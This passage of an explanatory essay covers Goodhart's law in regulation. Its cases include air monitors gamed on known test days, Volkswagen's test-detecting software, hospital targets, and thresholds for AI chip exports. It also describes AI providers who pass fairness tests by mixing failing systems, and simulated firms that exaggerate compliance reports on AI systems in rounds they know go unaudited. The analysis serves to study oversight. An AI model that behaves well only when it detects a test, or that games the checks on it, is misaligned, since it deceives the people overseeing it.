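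A model that scores 2 therefore has an expected true safety of only 1. Its true safety could be 2, with no luck in the test, but it is about 2.7 times as likely to be 1, with luck adding the other point, because being fairly good and fairly lucky is more common than being very good. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, but a regulator can reduce it. If the laboratory tested four units and averaged the results, a score of 2 would imply an expected safety of 1.6.

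With one unit per model and a cut-off of 2, about 8% of models pass. Their true safety averages 1.32, compared with 0 for all models. But the correlation between score and safety falls from 0.71 across all models to 0.37 among those that pass. The heaters on sale are therefore safer on average than before, although the score is now a much worse guide to which of them is safer.

Extremal failure happens when pressure pushes scores beyond the range in which anyone has observed them. Suppose that, leaving noise aside, true safety is $M - M^2/10$. A regulator that has only seen scores between 0 and 1 will think the relationship is a straight line, since $M^2/10$ is never more than 0.1 in that range. But safety peaks at a score of 5, and a heater that scores 10 is no safer than one that scores 0, perhaps because it gives off so little heat that people take it to bed. The relationship can also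 change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for.

In the causal case, the regulator's own action breaks the link. Perhaps cool casings never prevented many fires, and careful manufacturers fitted both good heat shields and good wiring. If the regulator now requires a heat shield on every heater and manufacturers honestly comply, scores will rise, but the number of fires will hardly change. The score will also no longer separate careful manufacturers from careless ones. M3 failed partly in this way, because the Bank's own reform changed what a rise in M3 meant.

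The adversarial mechanism requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. A manufacturer could run the test on 50 units and send the laboratory the coolest one. A model of average safety would then score about 2.25 on average, and would pass the cut-off of 2 about two times in three. The gains from testing more units shrink quickly, since choosing from 1,000 would raise the average score only to about 3.2. A hidden switch that cuts the power whenever the heater is in a laboratory has no such limit, and Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the "cobra effect" when a reward leads people to raise the measure in a way the regulator overlooked. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

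| Mechanism | Does it need a schemer? | What happens as pressure on the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | No | Scores overstate safety by more, though safety may still improve |
| Extremal | No | Little at first, then growing damage outside the range of past data |
| Causal | No | A strong intervention can do less good than a mild one |
| Adversarial | Yes | Higher stakes pay for more ingenuity |

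Catching every cheat would therefore leave three of the four mechanisms in place, but better measurement and more data would do little against a manufacturer with a hidden switch.

### How high can the bar go?

A higher cut-off always makes the average approved heater safer when the noise is well-behaved, but not when large errors are common enough. Suppose that one test in a thousand has a faulty sensor that adds 10 to the score. The average safety of approved heaters rises from 1.30 at a cut-off of 2 to 1.66 at 3, then falls to 1.55 at 4 and 0.04 at 6. A cut-off of 6 is hardly better than no test, because about 99% of the heaters that pass were tested with a faulty sensor.

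El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved a general version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The result depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They call the law weak when pushing the measure too far is merely useless, and strong when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum. Across the settings that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews, the benign case tends to occur when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, so that an extreme score is more likely to come from an excellent product than from a large error.

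Regulators rarely know the shape of these tails, since they have seen few extreme cases. A cautious regulator would not require scores far above those it has checked against real fires.

### When the measured task crowds out the rest

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do damage if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, and that a fixed wage could work better than any bonus.

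Suppose a heater firm's engineers divide their time between the casing, which the laboratory measures exactly, and the wiring, which nobody measures. Without a reward, they do some of both, out of pride or fear of lawsuits. A reward for work on the casing makes them work longer, but they get tired, so for every two extra hours on the casing they spend one hour less on the wiring. An hour on the casing prevents $100 of harm.

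If an hour on the wiring also prevents $100 of harm, an extra hour on the casing does $100 of good and costs $50 in neglected wiring. Its net value is $50, and this is the best reward to offer. If an hour on the wiring is worth $150, the best reward falls to $25. At $200 the best reward is zero, and beyond that the regulator should discourage work on the casing. In symbols, the best reward is

$$\alpha = B_1 - kB_2,$$

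where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and $k$ is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each extra measured one. If work on the casing made work on the wiring easier, $k$ would be negative and the reward should exceed $100. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also divides by a number that grows with the noise in the measure and with people's dislike of risk, so a noisy measure calls for a weaker incentive still.

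This changes the advice about fines. Polinsky and Shavell's rule that the expected fine should equal the harm corresponds here to a reward of $100 an hour. When an hour on the wiring is also worth $100, that reward is no better than none, because the engineers' last hours on the casing take $100 worth of effort and do only $50 of net good.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. Even the smallest reward for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Such bonuses are normal in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

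The argument depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work unprompted. If the engineers would ignore the wiring anyway, rewarding work on the casing takes no effort away from the wiring, and a strong incentive is fine. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the tasks between workers, so that those with easily measured tasks get strong incentives and the others get weak ones. An employer can do this more easily than a regulator, which usually has little say over who does what inside a firm.

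### Which failing AI systems can a test screen out?

A further problem for a regulator that can only test an AI system from outside is that the provider can mix systems together. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can design a scheme that keeps out every system that breaks a rule and still attracts every system that meets it.

In their scheme, a provider pays a fee $C$ to enter the market and chooses a licence $\pi$, which ties its earnings to its test results, up to a cap. The provider knows how its system behaves and enters only if it expects to earn more than the fee. Singh and colleagues proved that a perfect scheme exists if and only if the failing systems form a closed, convex set, which specialists call a credal set. "Closed" means roughly that borderline cases count as failures, and "convex" means that any random mixture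 of failing systems also fails.

Suppose a rule requires more than 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. System A is right 90% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second, and system B is the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that tosses a coin to choose the system for each question will be right 75% of the time for both groups, and will pass. The same trick works for rules that limit the gap between groups, because opposite biases in the two systems can cancel out.

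The regulator cannot easily forbid this. If neither A nor B expects to recover the fee, neither does the mixture, since its expected earnings are the average of theirs:

$$E_{\text{mix}}[\pi] = \tfrac12 E_A[\pi] + \tfrac12 E_B[\pi] \le C.$$

An honest single system that is right 75% of the time for both groups will have test results that look the same as the mixture's, so a licence that keeps out A and B will keep out the honest system too. A licence generous enough to attract the honest system would also be profitable for A or B.

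Singh and colleagues regard the mixture as a way around the rule, because the provider has not improved either system. This is debatable, since the mixture does give each group 75% accuracy, which may be all the legislature wanted. The rule is misconceived only if the legislature wanted a better system.

The theorem also treats the evidence as a single draw. A regulator that asks thousands of questions can estimate accuracy for each group separately and reject A and B individually. But more questions will not help it tell the coin-tossing provider from the honest one, because both give right and wrong answers at the same rates.

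Rules based on an average, such as a minimum overall accuracy, pass the convexity test. Checklists usually don't, because a provider can mix a system that fails one item with a system that fails another to get one that passes both. Singh and colleagues suggest two fixes. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing systems as failing, which stops providers from passing this way but shuts out some honest ones. Or it can replace the worst group's accuracy with a weighted average of all groups. An equal-weight average would give A, B and the honest system in the example the same 75%, so the regulator would no longer be enforcing the rule it wanted.

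In a simulation, Singh and colleagues let a provider choose at random among three forbidden patterns of results. A regulator that checked for each pattern separately licensed the provider, but one that checked for every mixture of the patterns did not. They also tested two systems that classify photographs of birds. The system that failed the rule had learned to rely on the background, because most waterbirds in its training photographs appeared over water. The second system was trained with a method designed to prevent this. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second system's licence grew to the cap, while the first never earned back its fee. The regulator had defined the forbidden mixtures in advance, which is harder when it doesn't know what shortcuts a system might have learned.

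### When is a degraded measure better than none?

A measure that has lost much of its accuracy can still be well worth using. The heater score is worth using only if the cut-off stays in the range where heaters with higher scores are still safer. With the faulty sensors, a cut-off of 3 worked well, but a cut-off of 6 was nearly worthless.

The gain also has to exceed the loss on tasks that nobody measures. If the engineers' hours respond steadily to the reward, any reward below twice the best one is better than none. When an hour on the wiring is worth $100, any reward below $100 helps. When it is worth $150, the limit is $50, and at $200 or more no reward helps. A regulator can therefore set a reward far from the best one and still do some good, as long as the unmeasured task isn't too valuable.

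Using a safety score as a target makes products safer only if enough firms find real improvement cheaper than faking it. Suppose 60 of 100 firms respond to the score by making better heaters and 40 fit a hidden switch. The score is misleading for 40 models, but 60 are safer than before. Whether the public gains on balance depends on what the fakery costs and how much people trust the score, because buyers who would have watched a heater carefully may leave a highly rated one running while they sleep.

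Without a score, the regulator may have to rely on inspectors' judgement, which is also noisy and which firms can also influence.

To find out whether these conditions hold, a regulator has to count fires separately from scores, which it may be reluctant to do. Goodhart noted that authorities that set a target often want to show they have met it, and may overlook manipulation so they can claim success.

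## What do firms and officials do when they know when they will be tested?

In the enforcement model, firms cannot predict inspections. But many real tests run on a published schedule or follow a fixed procedure, and Calvo and Wellisz's argument implies that people who can tell when they are being watched need to behave only then. Researchers can check this only with a second measurement, taken when the official one is not running. Such measurements are rare, but satellites now provide them for air pollution.

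### One day in six

The US Clean Air Act limits the fine particles in outdoor air. State and local agencies measure them at more than a thousand sites, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the readings to decide whether each county meets the limits. If a county fails, new factories there must install the cleanest technology available, whatever it costs, and the federal government can withhold money for roads.

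Many monitors collected particles on a filter that a technician had to change by hand. EPA let hundreds of sites run only one day in six to save money, and it published the dates a year ahead. EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it ran daily.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in every six. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and recorded how much sunlight particles blocked. Weather and business don't follow a six-day cycle, so average pollution should have been the same on monitored and unmonitored days. But particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

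Several checks point to the schedule as the cause. In the areas around 490 monitoring sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared after it shut down, although the official calendar continued. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. There was also no gap around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured toxic pollutants with no legal limit, so nobody had a reason to keep their readings down.

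The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit and was close to zero when they had been far below it. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it had monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitored days rather than shifted them to other days. The schedule did reduce pollution, but only on the days it covered, so the readings made the air on other days look cleaner than it was.

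It is less clear who was responsible. EPA judges whole counties, so one factory gains little by cutting back alone. Factories also don't usually see last month's readings, but local governments do. Local governments also issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that one was about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings, too few to explain much of the gap, but it does show officials responding to the monitoring schedule.

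Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product plants. These plants run at roughly 60% of capacity, so they have room to shift work from one day to another. Doing this would be much more expensive for coal-fired power stations, which often run around the clock.

### A second look in 2025

The EPA Office of Inspector General returned to the question with newer data. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that fine-particle pollution between 2014 and 2020 was about 4% higher when daily monitors were down and about 9% higher when one-day-in-three monitors were off. Its analysis of one-day-in-six monitors was inconclusive. This is nearly the reverse of Zou's result, since Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% at one-day-in-three sites, too small to distinguish from zero.

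The years and the pollution data differ, and the Inspector General's method is also weaker. The Inspector General compared averages without allowing for location, season or weather, and did not remove wildfire smoke. The pollution figures came from a model that combined satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so the estimates might change when a monitor is switched off even if emissions do not.

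A site-by-site comparison is more informative. Of 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 (35.7%) had significantly dirtier air when the monitor was off, and only 17 had significantly cleaner air. Chance would not produce so large a difference. The same comparison at 609 daily sites found dirtier air at 22 and cleaner air at 24, about what we would expect without gaming, although a looser statistical test found dirtier air at 71 and cleaner air at 43. The 4% figure for daily monitors is therefore poor evidence of manipulation, and the figure for intermittent monitors deserves more attention.

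The EPA Office of Inspector General did not accuse any site of wrongdoing. EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. Industry representatives had told the agency that plants would not find it worthwhile to adjust to the schedule. Even so, allowing for the gap would turn a pass under the 2024 particle standard into a failure at 31 sites.

EPA stopped posting the calendar in December 2024 and agreed to build a tool that screens for suspicious sites. Hiding the calendar should make it harder for factories to plan around it, but state and local agencies still receive it, and Zou's evidence partly implicates them. More frequent monitoring is the more complete remedy. Between 2014 and 2023, the share of fine-particle sites on intermittent schedules fell from 58% to 20%.

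### Turning off the monitor

An air pollution monitor that is supposed to run every day leaves no scheduled gaps to exploit, but someone can still switch it off. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge. A particle monitor on a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around the resulting traffic jams, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment fault. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, which is consistent with either a fault or a deliberate shutdown.

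Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a pattern instead of trying to settle that one case. State agencies run the monitors and forecast pollution, and the rules typically let a monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings. Gaps that large can hide a violation. Suppose a 90-day quarter has 20 days with 40 micrograms of particles per cubic metre and 70 days with 10. The true average is 16.7, above the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. If the monitor misses the 20 dirty days, it still supplies 78% of its scheduled readings, and the recorded average falls to 10.

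Mu, Rubin and Zou used pollution alerts to identify the days when officials expected bad air. The Jersey City monitor normally delivered 88% of its readings. On alert days the rate fell by about 28 percentage points, or a third. To test whether this was a coincidence, they assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. A change as large as the real one, measured over the week around each alert, appeared in 1.4% of the trials.

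They then tested 1,359 monitors for six pollutants in 167 counties. The average monitor showed no sign of gaming, but 11.7% had a suspicious pattern, compared with about 5% expected by chance. These flagged monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, including 23 of 86 monitors around Phoenix. Monitors in counties that already failed the air standards were more likely to be flagged. Estimates from neighbouring monitors suggest that the flagged particle monitors missed unusually dirty air, with levels above 15 micrograms per cubic metre on 23% of their days without readings.

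EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies may take monitors down for maintenance to prepare them for an approaching pollution episode. This innocent explanation would account for some readings going missing before an alert. It less easily explains why agencies would schedule so much maintenance for the alert day itself, or why the pattern would be stronger in counties that fail the standards. The statistics do not establish intent, but the readings are biased either way.

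Catching this by hand would be slow. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points in detail. The Inspector General estimated that the agency submits about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers. A rule that penalises gaps in the data would need fewer auditors. The Acid Rain Program for power stations has such a rule, which replaces missing readings with deliberately high estimates.

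### A car that recognised the test

Volkswagen's cars had software that detected when an emissions test was under way, so the company did not need to know the test date in advance. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a set pattern of speeds. According to the notice of violation that EPA sent the company in September 2015, the software detected these tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure.

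Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected whether the car was being tested for emissions. During a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and cars with the smaller engines then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Cars with the larger 3.0-litre engine emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 diesel cars with such software were sold in the United States, from the 2009 to 2016 model years.

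Laboratory tests did not reveal this, because the cars really were clean in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured exhaust on the road. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The two cars didn't need to be a representative sample, because no honestly certified car should exceed its certified level by so much.

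EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. Within a week of notifying Volkswagen of the violations, EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks.

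Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017, including obstruction of justice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, civil penalties of $1.5 billion, an outside monitor, and charges against six executives and employees. The company had already agreed to a $15.3 billion civil settlement to buy back or repair cars, according to the ABA Journal's *Volkswagen agrees to pay $4.3B in penalties in emissions scandal*.

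Together these sums come to about $33,000 for each car, though some of the money bought back vehicles that still had value. If cheating saved the company $1,000 a car, even a 4% chance of having to pay would have made it unprofitable on average. Either those responsible thought the chance was smaller than that, or they weren't weighing the company's money as they would in the enforcement model. The case also shows how little a heavy fine can do when the product can detect the regulator's only regular test, since the cars were on sale for years before anyone outside the company knew about the cheating.

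### The legal version

Carmakers can legally do much better in the laboratory than on the road. The European Union long used a gentle laboratory drive to enforce its limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions, which depend on fuel use. The rules let carmakers run the test in a warm laboratory and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. In its *From Laboratory to Road* series, the International Council on Clean Transportation compared official figures with drivers' fuel records. Real consumption was about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 39% above it for those sold in 2017.

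Official carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell by about 30% over the same period. Allowing for the wider gap between laboratory and road results, emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. The limits did make cars more efficient, but about two thirds of the official reduction appeared only in laboratory tests.

A more demanding test began replacing the old one in 2017. The gap shrank at first, but the Council later estimated that it rose from about 8% for new cars in 2018 to 14% in 2022. Since 2021, the EU has also required most new cars to carry a meter that records actual fuel use. In its first report on the data, in 2024, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as officially stated, mainly because drivers charged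 them less often than assumed in the test. Carmakers benefit from this last gap, but it can arise without any trickery on their part.

### Hospitals and ambulances

In the early 2000s the English health service published star ratings for its hospitals and ambulance services, and managers who missed key targets could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) asked how much of the improvement that followed was real. In the reported figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004, and very long waits for planned operations nearly disappeared.

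Bevan and Hood checked for gaming by comparing the reported figures with other evidence. Officially, 96% of emergency patients in 2004–05 were in and out within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. Some hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when they knew the government would measure their performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when a patient entered the hospital.

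Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Accurately recorded response times should tail off smoothly on either side of eight minutes, but some services reported a spike in calls just below it and very few just above. A government inspectorate found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times.

Bevan and Hood distinguish such false figures from two other outcomes. In one, performance improves on the target without getting worse elsewhere, which is what the government wanted. In the other, staff meet the target by neglecting something nobody measures, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients are thought to have lost some of their sight as a result. The figures for new patients were accurate, so auditors checking the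 data would have found nothing wrong.

Nobody had audited the data systematically, so it was impossible to say how much of the overall improvement was genuine. Some of it very probably was, but if the patients' survey is right and the official figure is wrong, the targets may have done much less for emergency care than ministers believed.

### Which audits resist gaming?

Field evidence rarely shows how the same firm would behave under different audit rules. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate this for companies that must report regularly on an AI system or an online platform. In each of 12 rounds, a firm reports a score between 0 and 1 and the number of cases $n$ behind it. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true score and objects if the reported score $\hat m$ differs from it by more than

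$$1.96\sqrt{\hat m(1-\hat m)/n}.$$

This margin allows for chance. For a score near 0.5, the margin is about 0.03 with 1,000 cases and about 0.10 with 100, so an exaggeration of 0.05 would exceed it only in the larger sample.

The simulated firms use five strategies. They can report old results, add a constant 0.05 to the score, pick the best of five defensible ways to calculate it, exaggerate while shrinking the sample, or exaggerate only in rounds they know the auditor will skip. For three of these strategies, the table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor catches the firm.

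| Audit policy | Constant exaggeration | Exaggeration in unaudited rounds only | Exaggeration with a small sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, date known | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, dates known | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with at least 500 cases required | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |
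| Four random rounds, dates secret | 1.3 | 2.1 (the firm guesses the dates) | Not tested |

Choosing the dates at random does not help against a firm that knows them. When the same random dates were kept secret, the firm was exposed in every run, even when it tried to guess them. Secrecy would not help against small samples, because they provide too little evidence to prove anything on any date. A minimum sample size does help, but it also flags honest firms that have few cases. Compared with audits every third round, extra audits after a suspicious gap halved the exaggeration that went unaudited among firms that always added 0.05. However, the extra audits never began for firms that were honest whenever they were audited.

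Burnat and Davidson warn that none of this shows how common such gaming is. Their simulated firms follow fixed instructions and have no profits to protect, so the simulation also cannot show that any strategy would be worth its cost. It also gives the auditor an advantage by revealing the exact truth in every audited round.

### When a predictable test is enough

In most of these cases, people could predict the test, could improve the result cheaply for a short time, and faced no routine second measurement that would expose the difference. A published calendar did not produce a gap between test days and other days around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit, because nobody had anything to gain. Even when people have something to gain, an announced test can work well if passing it requires a lasting change. A factory that can meet an emission limit only by installing a new furnace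 will probably run that furnace on other days too.

The three conditions also suggest where to spend money. Secret test dates cost little but work only if they stay secret from everyone with an interest in the result, including the officials who run the test. Continuous measurement removes the choice of day, but someone then has to account for gaps in the record. A second measure can be crude if it is independent of the official test, as the satellite readings and the road tests that exposed Volkswagen were. The satellite measured each place only once a day, through the whole depth of the atmosphere, and the road tests covered only a few cars.

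It is hard to say how widespread this behaviour is, because researchers can find it only where a second measure exists. The average air monitor in Mu, Rubin and Zou's sample was run honestly, which suggests that not everybody cheats. But regulators who looked only at official test results would have thought Volkswagen was honest too.

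## What happens when a law draws its line at a technical number?

Lawmakers can avoid arguments about testing by setting a threshold for a fixed technical property, such as a chip's top speed or the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and regulating everything above it. A chip's top speed is the same every day, so firms have less room to cheat than they do with car emissions, which can be low on the day of a test and high for the rest of the year. But firms can still design products that fall just below the threshold, and the technology can change until the threshold no longer separates dangerous products from harmless ones.

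### Why laws use numbers, and how the numbers go wrong

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer observed that "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely". Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but an officer needs only a radar gun to enforce the limit, and the driver has little to dispute. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, uses this example to show that a good rule can rest on an imperfect proxy. A rule becomes misspecified when the proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose.

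A misspecified rule can cover too much or too little. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the treaty didn't count a missile as in orbit if it came down before completing a full circle of the Earth. The Soviet Union planned to use such missiles, and the two countries didn't agree to ban them until 1979.

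The Rio, an early portable music player, escaped a 1992 law because of how the law defined a "digital musical recording." The law made manufacturers pay royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tape, and its definition left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The Rio copied its music from a hard drive. When the record industry sued, a federal appeals court acknowledged that a ruling for the manufacturer would "effectively eviscerate" the law, but ruled for the manufacturer anyway because the wording was clear. The gap existed because Congress had expected a different technology, not because anyone had gamed the definition when it was written.

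### Supercomputers in the 1990s

A rule can also start out well but need constant revision. The United States restricted exports of supercomputers that other countries could use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Foreign manufacturers were soon selling machines above that limit, so the restriction cost American firms sales without keeping the machines from anyone. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three more times in 2000, to 20,000 million, 28,000 million and finally 85,000 million. The limit had grown about 436-fold since 1991, doubling roughly once a year.

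Raising the limit exempted machines that no longer needed controlling, but it did nothing about clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work on one problem. Suppose that in 1998, when the limit was 7,000 million operations per second, someone bought ten computers rated at 6,000 million each. Each was legal to export, but together they could in theory perform 60,000 million operations per second. The real figure would be lower because linked computers spend time waiting for one another. No limit on single machines could stop this without also covering ordinary business computers. The government still kept the measure until 2006, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts nearly seven years in which the measure had no significant relation to its purpose.

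### Chips made to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) predicted that enforcement would take a lot of the bureau's resources and that significant changes to the rules were "virtually guaranteed".

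The rule covered only chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, therefore had to get below only one of them. It cut the data speed of the A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second without changing its processing performance, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

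In October 2023, BIS replaced the rule's limit on data speed with one on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Performance density is processing performance divided by chip area, so a manufacturer can no longer escape the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Exporters also had to notify the bureau about certain chips just below the line, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, while chips for consumer products got an exemption. The new limits applied to the A800 and H800 within a week. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the line again, she would control it "the very next day."

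Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 US export limits, and the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025. In December 2024, BIS also extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that earlier hardware rules concentrated on the processors.

Politics changed the rules as much as engineering did. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for chip exports worldwide and limited how many chips many countries could receive. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration announced before the May compliance deadline that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which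 has more than three times the processing performance at which the 2023 limit begins. The limit still measured a chip's power as well as it had before, but the government was now willing to sell more powerful chips. Since January 2026 BIS has considered such sales case by case, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entering the country for the test.

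### Renting what one may not buy

All these limits applied to exporting chips, but a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without anyone shipping it to China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of American cloud companies such as Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

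Renting was not clearly illegal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that the controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests some doubt that it already had that power.

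It acted without the bill in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already providing more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

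BIS seems to have learned from the clusters of the 1990s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers" that share work, and it can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It could run many copies of a finished model this way, but training one large model would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

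The new rule is harder to enforce than a limit on a chip's speed. Anyone can look up the performance of an H100, but finding out who rents it means tracing the ownership of a data centre's customers. Suppliers have to ask the data centre, which has to ask its customers, and some of them have strong reasons to hide behind an intermediary. Information can be lost at each step, as it is between levels of a hierarchy. Even the older ownership rule needed explaining. In May 2026 BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* to clarify that the licence requirement has covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad since November 2023.

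### Smuggling, and the bureau that has to stop it

In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Court cases cover only the smugglers who got caught. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 a chip, the network's $160 million would have bought about 5,300 chips, or less than 4% of the middle estimate. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how likely smuggling is to be detected.

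BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 and between 500 and 600 staff. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. One smuggling network handled chips worth most of what the whole bureau spends in a year, and the bureau also has to enforce controls on many other goods, including those that Russia wants for its war in Ukraine. A few prosecutions can still deter large, respectable distributors, which have a lot to lose. They are less likely to deter a shell company set up to make a single sale, because it has much less to lose and Polinsky and Shavell's limit on what a violator can pay fully applies to it.

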